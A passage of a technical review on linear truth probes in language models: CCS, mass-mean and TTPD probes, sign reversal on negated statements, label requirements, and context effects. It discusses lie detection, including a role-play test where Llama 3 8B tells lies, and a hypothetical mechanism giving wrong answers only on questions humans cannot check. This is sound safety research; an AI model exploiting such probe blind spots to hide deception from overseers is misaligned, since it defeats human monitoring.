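The first two statements fix the sign of all three candidates, because each candidate should classify the first as true and the second as false. For the same reason, they don't distinguish the candidates from one another. The statement about brains rules out typical belief, but a researcher who relies on experts for labels can't use the last row to separate truth from expert belief. The experts would label that true statement "false", and the label would wrongly count as evidence against the truth candidate.

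When correct labels exist for questions on which the two probes disagree, they are worth looking for. If the candidate for truth never makes a mistake, one such label rules out the other probe. If the probes disagree on 2 percent of questions, a random sample of 228 labelled questions has a 99 percent chance of including at least one disagreement. The general bound is about 23,000 labels, because it allows for the best candidate also making mistakes. A researcher can reduce the number of labels needed by first running both probes on unlabelled questions, then paying an expert to label only those on which they differ.

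Different training methods may produce similar candidates. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the top principal component gave the same answer more often than independent probes of the same accuracy would. A list of candidates from several methods could therefore contain near-duplicates and omit truth.

In the quirky models, labelled examples from Alice's contexts cannot establish whether a probe tracks the correct answer or what the model will say. The model is trained to answer correctly in those contexts, so the two have almost the same labels, even across thousands of examples. Probes in the middle layers still tended to follow the correct answer when the context changed to Bob's. The labels did not force this result; it depended on which of the two was easier to read from the activations at that layer.

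Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a harder version of the problem that their experiments do not cover. A model might always use a mechanism that does not track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions that people cannot check. Every available label would then fit both this mechanism and the truth, and collecting more labels would not help.

### Whether there are only a few candidates

Burns argued in 2022 that the list of candidates will be short. A language model more capable than people might represent both whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it, since both help it predict text. Representing what, say, Bill Gates would think of every statement would be of little use for prediction unless the prompt mentioned him. Researchers could find one feature that behaves like truth, then search for others uncorrelated with those already found until none were left.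 Burns expected that one to three bits of information, enough to distinguish two to eight candidates, would then pick out the model's own view, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not change the problem much. The bound above supports this last claim, provided that there are labelled examples on which the candidates disagree.

Labelled examples do not exist for questions beyond human knowledge, so Burns proposed using confidence to distinguish the model's own view from its representation of human belief. If no person has any idea of the answer, the feature for human belief should be close to 50 percent, while the feature for the model's own view should be near 0 or 100 percent. People are often confident and wrong, which would make the human feature confident too, but Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. This works for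 human belief, but a model might also represent a fictional expert who is confident about everything. Confidence can also mislead, as it did with the two UnifiedQA probes that Fry and colleagues compared. Nor does confidence determine the sign, although a few easy labelled facts would settle that for each candidate feature.

The main disagreement is about how long the list is. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model benefits from tracking many people's beliefs, and a reader also raised a geometric objection in the discussion of Burns's proposal. Suppose a model stores each of d facts along its own axis, with a true statement at 1 and its negation at −1. Then any direction whose entries are all 1 or −1 gives opposite scores to every statement and its negation, and there are 2ᵈ such directions. Someone replied that a model with a limited number of parameters cannot compute exponentially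 many features. Both can be right, because a probe could use directions that don't correspond to anything the model computes. For a linear probe trained only on consistency, the relevant number is the larger one, the number of directions it could use, so Burns's argument needs a search that prefers what the model computes.

The work on quirky models offers some support for the idea that a language model represents only a few sets of beliefs at once. Mallen and colleagues consider it implausible that, in most contexts, an ordinary language model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows, because its activations have limited room. But they trained each model with only two characters, and they suggest varying the number and frequency of characters to find out how many sets of beliefs a model can represent at once.

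## Truth probes whose sign reverses on negated statements

Labelled examples fix a probe's sign only for the kinds of statement they cover. Negation is the best-studied case where the sign can fail to carry over to other statements. Bürger and colleagues use "polarity" for whether a statement is affirmative ("Paris is in Japan") or negated ("Paris is not in Japan"). Statements of either polarity can be true or false.

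### The first failures

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. The network was highly accurate, but it was trained only on affirmative statements. According to Bürger and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that the classifier failed on negated statements, and concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found the same weakness in CCS, and that including negated statements in the training data did not fix it.

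Marks and Tegmark responded with matched datasets that pair each affirmative statement, such as one about a city's location, with its negation. A linear probe trained only on affirmative statements again failed on negated ones. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic worked on both kinds of statement about other topics. The near-perfect scores on negated translations in *How High Is 0.6?* are an example of this transfer.

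These results left two explanations open. The models might have one general truth direction that affirmative training data fail to isolate, or a separate direction for each type of statement.

### One direction for truth and one for truth times polarity

Bürger and colleagues code truth as τ = 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and polarity as p = 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. They approximate the activation of a statement by

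a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the average activation of the statement's dataset. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones.

| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 |
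| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column gives the truth value that each statement would have without the word "not". A probe along t_P therefore classifies "Paris is not in Japan" as if it were "Paris is in Japan". In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, the AUROC along t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Along t_G, the AUROC was 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements combined.

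Training a probe only on affirmative statements does not distinguish t_G from t_P, because τ and τp are equal throughout the training data. The probe will usually read some mixture of the two. For example, if t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, c), and the probe adds the two coordinates, then, ignoring μ, a true affirmative statement scores 1 + c and a true negated one scores 1 − c. False statements get the negatives of these scores. The accuracies below assume a threshold of zero and normally distributed score noise with a standard deviation of 1.

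| Strength c of t_P | Score of a true affirmative statement | Score of a true negated statement | Accuracy on affirmative statements | Accuracy on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 93% | 69% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 99.9% | 16% |

The sign reverses only if t_P contributes more to the score than t_G. If they contribute equally, the score doesn't separate true negated statements from false ones, and flipping the probe's sign doesn't help. Accuracy on affirmative statements cannot be used to detect the reversal, because the probe that reverses is the most accurate on them.

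For a mass-mean probe we can say exactly when this happens. Trained on affirmative statements, it has weights proportional to t_G + t_P. True negated statements lie at t_G − t_P, so their score is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe reverses if t_P is the longer vector. Lengths depend on the coordinates of the activations, so a mass-mean probe may reverse in one model but not in a linearly equivalent one.

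Both outcomes occur. In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, true and false negated statements overlap along the direction learned from affirmative ones, so the signal mostly vanishes. The early-layer probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, as they would if t_P were much stronger than t_G in those layers. A model might connect Paris with France within a few layers and process "not" only later, but the reversal alone doesn't establish that.

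### Separating the two directions

Bürger and colleagues estimate t_G and t_P by least squares from statements labelled with both truth and polarity. With balanced data, half the difference between the average true and average false activations equals the fitted t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. If these are (1, 2) and (1, −2), their mean is t_G = (1, 0) and half their difference is t_P = (0, 2). The truth labels fix the sign of t_G, but the sign of t_P is a convention. Coding negated statements as 1 and affirmative ones as −1 would reverse it without changing the fit.

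An affirmative truth direction, t_G + t_P, and a negated one, t_G − t_P, span the same plane as t_G and t_P, so one could instead sort statements by polarity and use the matching direction for each. Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because activations for true and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along t_G but not along t_P. The model seems to treat these statements as neither affirmative nor negated, so a method that chooses a direction by polarity would have no rule for them.

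After the researchers averaged the activations of true and of false statements in each dataset, the first two principal components explained more than 60 percent of the remaining variance and nearly coincided with the directions t_G and t_P, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97. The same two components explain only about 10 percent of the variance in the raw activations. Adding compound statements and German translations did not produce a third important component. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models, but the researchers leave open whether other kinds of statement would add dimensions.

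Their classifier, TTPD, projects an activation onto t_G and onto a third direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, then fits a logistic regression to the two projections. It needs the second projection because the best threshold differs slightly between affirmative and negated statements. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over training runs, for probes trained on both kinds of statement.

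| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 84.8 ± 6.4 |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 93.8 ± 1.5 | 79 ± 8 | 90.5 ± 1.5 | 73 ± 12 |

On unseen topics, ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD, so balanced training data already solve most of the problem with negation. TTPD's advantage appears in the role-play test, where Llama 3 8B played characters such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. That test has only 49 clear lies and 55 clear honest replies, which one of the researchers sorted by hand. Most lies also came from scenarios with an incentive to lie, so a classifier might partly detect the incentive. TTPD correctly classified 82 percent of honest replies given despite an incentive to lie, but there were only six such replies.

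### Finding the directions with eigenvectors

Schouten and Bloem recovered the same structure in Llama 2 7B with their eigenvalue method, using four statements per city like the four about Paris. The method looks for directions along which the four activations sum to zero. In the table about Paris, the columns τ, p and τp each sum to zero, so all three features qualify. On held-out cities, the first eigenvector separated true from false statements, the second separated statements by whether they would be true with any "not" removed, and the third separated affirmative from negated statements.

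Bürger and colleagues counted two dimensions instead of three because they subtracted the average of each dataset, which removes the effect of polarity itself. Schouten and Bloem report that the three directions are orthogonal, but this is not evidence about the model, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be orthogonal. The replication also covers only one model and one topic.

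Truth labels are not needed to compute these directions or to tell which one represents truth. Adding "not" to a statement reverses τ but leaves τp unchanged. If these are the only two candidates, the direction whose score changes sign between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" must therefore be the truth direction. Which end of it means "true" remains undetermined.

For the same reason, CCS should not learn t_P when each contrast pair consists of a statement and its negation. Both have the same value of τp, so a confident probe along t_P would violate the consistency term. Bürger and colleagues built their pairs this way, but the accuracy of CCS on unseen topics still varied by several points between runs. Training does not reliably find t_G, even though the objective excludes a pure t_P probe.

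### Polarity-Aware CCS

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025, published at the AAAI conference in 2026) measures how CCS probes respond to opposed statements. Its method, Polarity-Aware CCS, keeps the CCS training objective and adds two scores. The statements are harmful or safe claims about social groups, so the labels concern harm rather than truth. One dataset uses "not" to form opposed pairs, such as "Men are simply more logical than women" and "Men are not better at logic than women". Another also includes pairs opposed through different wording.

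The researchers append "Yes" and "No" to both statements of a pair and apply the probe to all four texts. Let s₊ and s₋ be its probabilities for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ those for the harmful one. Rejecting a harmful statement should resemble accepting the safe one, so s₊ should be close to h₋, and s₋ close to h₊. Polar consistency measures the departure from this:

PC = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] · sign(s₊ − h₊) · sign(h₋ − s₋).

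The contradiction index, CI = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Values near zero are best for both scores. The first three rows below are simulated examples from the paper, and the other three apply the same formulas to new cases.

| Probe | s₊ | s₋ | h₊ | h₋ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
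| Prefers the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| The paper's "inverted" case | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Ignores "not" | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Ignores "not", with slightly different noise | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.12 | −0.64 | 0.84 |
| Always gives 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The probe in the "inverted" case accepts both statements, so the problem is not a wrong sign. Averaged over "Yes" and "No", it gives the safe statement 0.74 and the harmful one 0.69. The paper doesn't report how many trained probes behave this way. A count of negative PC values would be hard to interpret, because when "not" has little effect on a probe, the two statements get almost the same score and tiny differences determine whether its PC is 0.64 or −0.64. The contradiction index detects this failure more reliably.

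Neither score can detect a wrong sign. Replacing every probability p with 1 − p leaves PC unchanged, and leaves CI unchanged if the four probabilities add up to 2. The sign of a CCS probe is arbitrary, so the same activations could produce either of the first two rows, though the paper describes a probe that prefers harmful statements as consistent "in the undesired direction". The paper also lists both rows with an accuracy of at least 0.75, which is possible only if either orientation counts as correct.

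The researchers applied the method to every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, DeBERTa, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28 percent of layers separated harmful from safe statements with an accuracy of at least 0.75, compared with 1.6 percent in smaller models. Instruction-tuned models tended to have higher accuracy and lower contradiction scores than base models.

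A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average, whereas the two ways of building pairs differed by only 0.030 and 0.073. The longer version of *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* reports that other replacements, such as "moo" and "432", also lowered accuracy wherever the probe had separated the statements well. Since "not" occurs in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, a probe that only detected the word would have scored close to chance. Together, these results are good evidence that the successful probes use negation in combination with the rest of the sentence.

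The evidence that their outputs are coherent is weaker. In the larger models, the median contradiction index was 0.410 among layers with an accuracy of at least 0.75. That is much closer to 0.5, the index of a probe that always answers 0.5, than to the ideal example's 0.17.

### Preceding text

The text before a statement can also change where the statement's activation lies along a truth direction. Schouten and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 and OLMo models by placing a premise before a hypothesis and describing the premise as "correct" or "incorrect". In the SNLI dataset, for example, the premise that four children are playing in water supports the hypothesis that the children are wet. The EntailmentBank dataset uses school-level science questions. The table shows the average probability that logistic-regression probes of Llama 2 7B gave to supported hypotheses, at the layer with the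 best accuracy.

| Dataset | Premises in the probe's training data | No premise | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| SNLI | No | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| SNLI | Yes | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The probes responded to relevant premises even when their training data contained none. But on SNLI, a supporting premise raised the probability even when the text described it as incorrect, and in one case more than when the text described it as correct. Such a result could be reasonable on EntailmentBank, because a model may have learned that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and a denial may not change its output. SNLI describes pictures that the model has no access to, so the model has no such knowledge to use. Denying a premise seems to have had little effect there, much as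 "not" does not affect the output of a probe along t_P.

Unrelated premises also changed the probabilities, and for probes trained without premises they did so about as much as relevant ones. For probes trained with premises, the effect of an unrelated premise was 58 percent as large as that of the relevant premise on EntailmentBank and 72 percent as large on SNLI. A probe can therefore have the correct sign on average even when context moves the scores of individual statements across its threshold.

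These directions appear to influence the model's reasoning. In Llama 2 13B, the researchers shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. This lowered the probability of hypotheses that followed from those premises by at most about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of hypotheses that the premises contradicted.

Training a probe on both polarities does not ensure that it will work in another format. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a probe trained on both polarities of the Marks–Tegmark and Bürger datasets. The probe can struggle in conversations because its training statements lack the formatting that surrounds a chat message, so the researchers built a second version adapted to chat.

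### Telling the causes of below-chance accuracy apart

An accuracy well below 50 percent has three main explanations. The probe may have had the wrong sign from the start, its sign may have changed between the training and test data, or it may track another feature that happens to be negatively correlated with truth in the test data. The remedies differ, so it is worth finding out which explanation applies before reversing the sign.

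Accuracy below 50 percent can have two simpler causes than a reversed sign. A small shortfall may be chance, since a probe that guesses on 400 questions scores below 47.5 percent about one time in six. The threshold may also be wrong. If 90 percent of the test statements are false and the probe labels them all true, its accuracy is 10 percent even if it scores every true statement higher than every false one. Bürger and colleagues found a milder case with TTPD on statements about cities. The AUROC was 1.0, but the probe misclassified about 200 statements, all of them false. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, a wrong threshold can't explain an AUROC well below 0.5.

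Testing the probe on labelled examples of the kind it was trained on shows whether its initial sign is wrong. If the probe's AUROC on these examples is below 0.5, the usual vote corrects the sign. If its AUROC is above 0.5 on these examples but below 0.5 on the test data, one of the other two explanations must hold, and comparing overall scores can't show which.

Suppose the rival feature is pleasantness, which Schouten and Bloem's leading direction seemed to track on COPA. Suppose also that pleasantness agrees with truth (true statements are pleasant and false ones unpleasant) in 90 percent of the training data but only 10 percent of the test data. A probe that tracks pleasantness perfectly then scores 90 percent on the training data and 10 percent on the test data. A truth probe with 90 percent accuracy gets the same scores if its sign reverses on the test data. Splitting the test statements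 by whether pleasantness agrees with truth distinguishes the two probes, provided the truth probe's errors are unrelated to pleasantness.

| Cause | Training data | Test data | Test statements where pleasantness agrees with truth | Test statements where it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign from the start | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Sign changed between datasets | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
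| Probe tracks pleasantness | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

Reversing the probe in the last row would raise its test accuracy to 90 percent, but it would still measure pleasantness and would fail again as soon as the mix of statements changed. The test works only for rival features that the researcher has thought of and can label.

This split is impossible for the feature τp, which agrees with truth on every affirmative statement and disagrees on every negated one. A probe that reads only t_P and one that reads a mixture dominated by t_P both reverse on negation. We can tell them apart using number comparisons, at least in models where true and false comparisons separate only along t_G. In the earlier example with c = 2, the mixture scores true comparisons at 1 and false ones at −1, so its sign is right, while the pure t_P probe scores both at zero. Retraining on both polarities could isolate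 the usable truth signal in the mixture. The pure t_P probe has no such signal, but someone who knows each statement's polarity could still use it by reversing its answers on negated statements.
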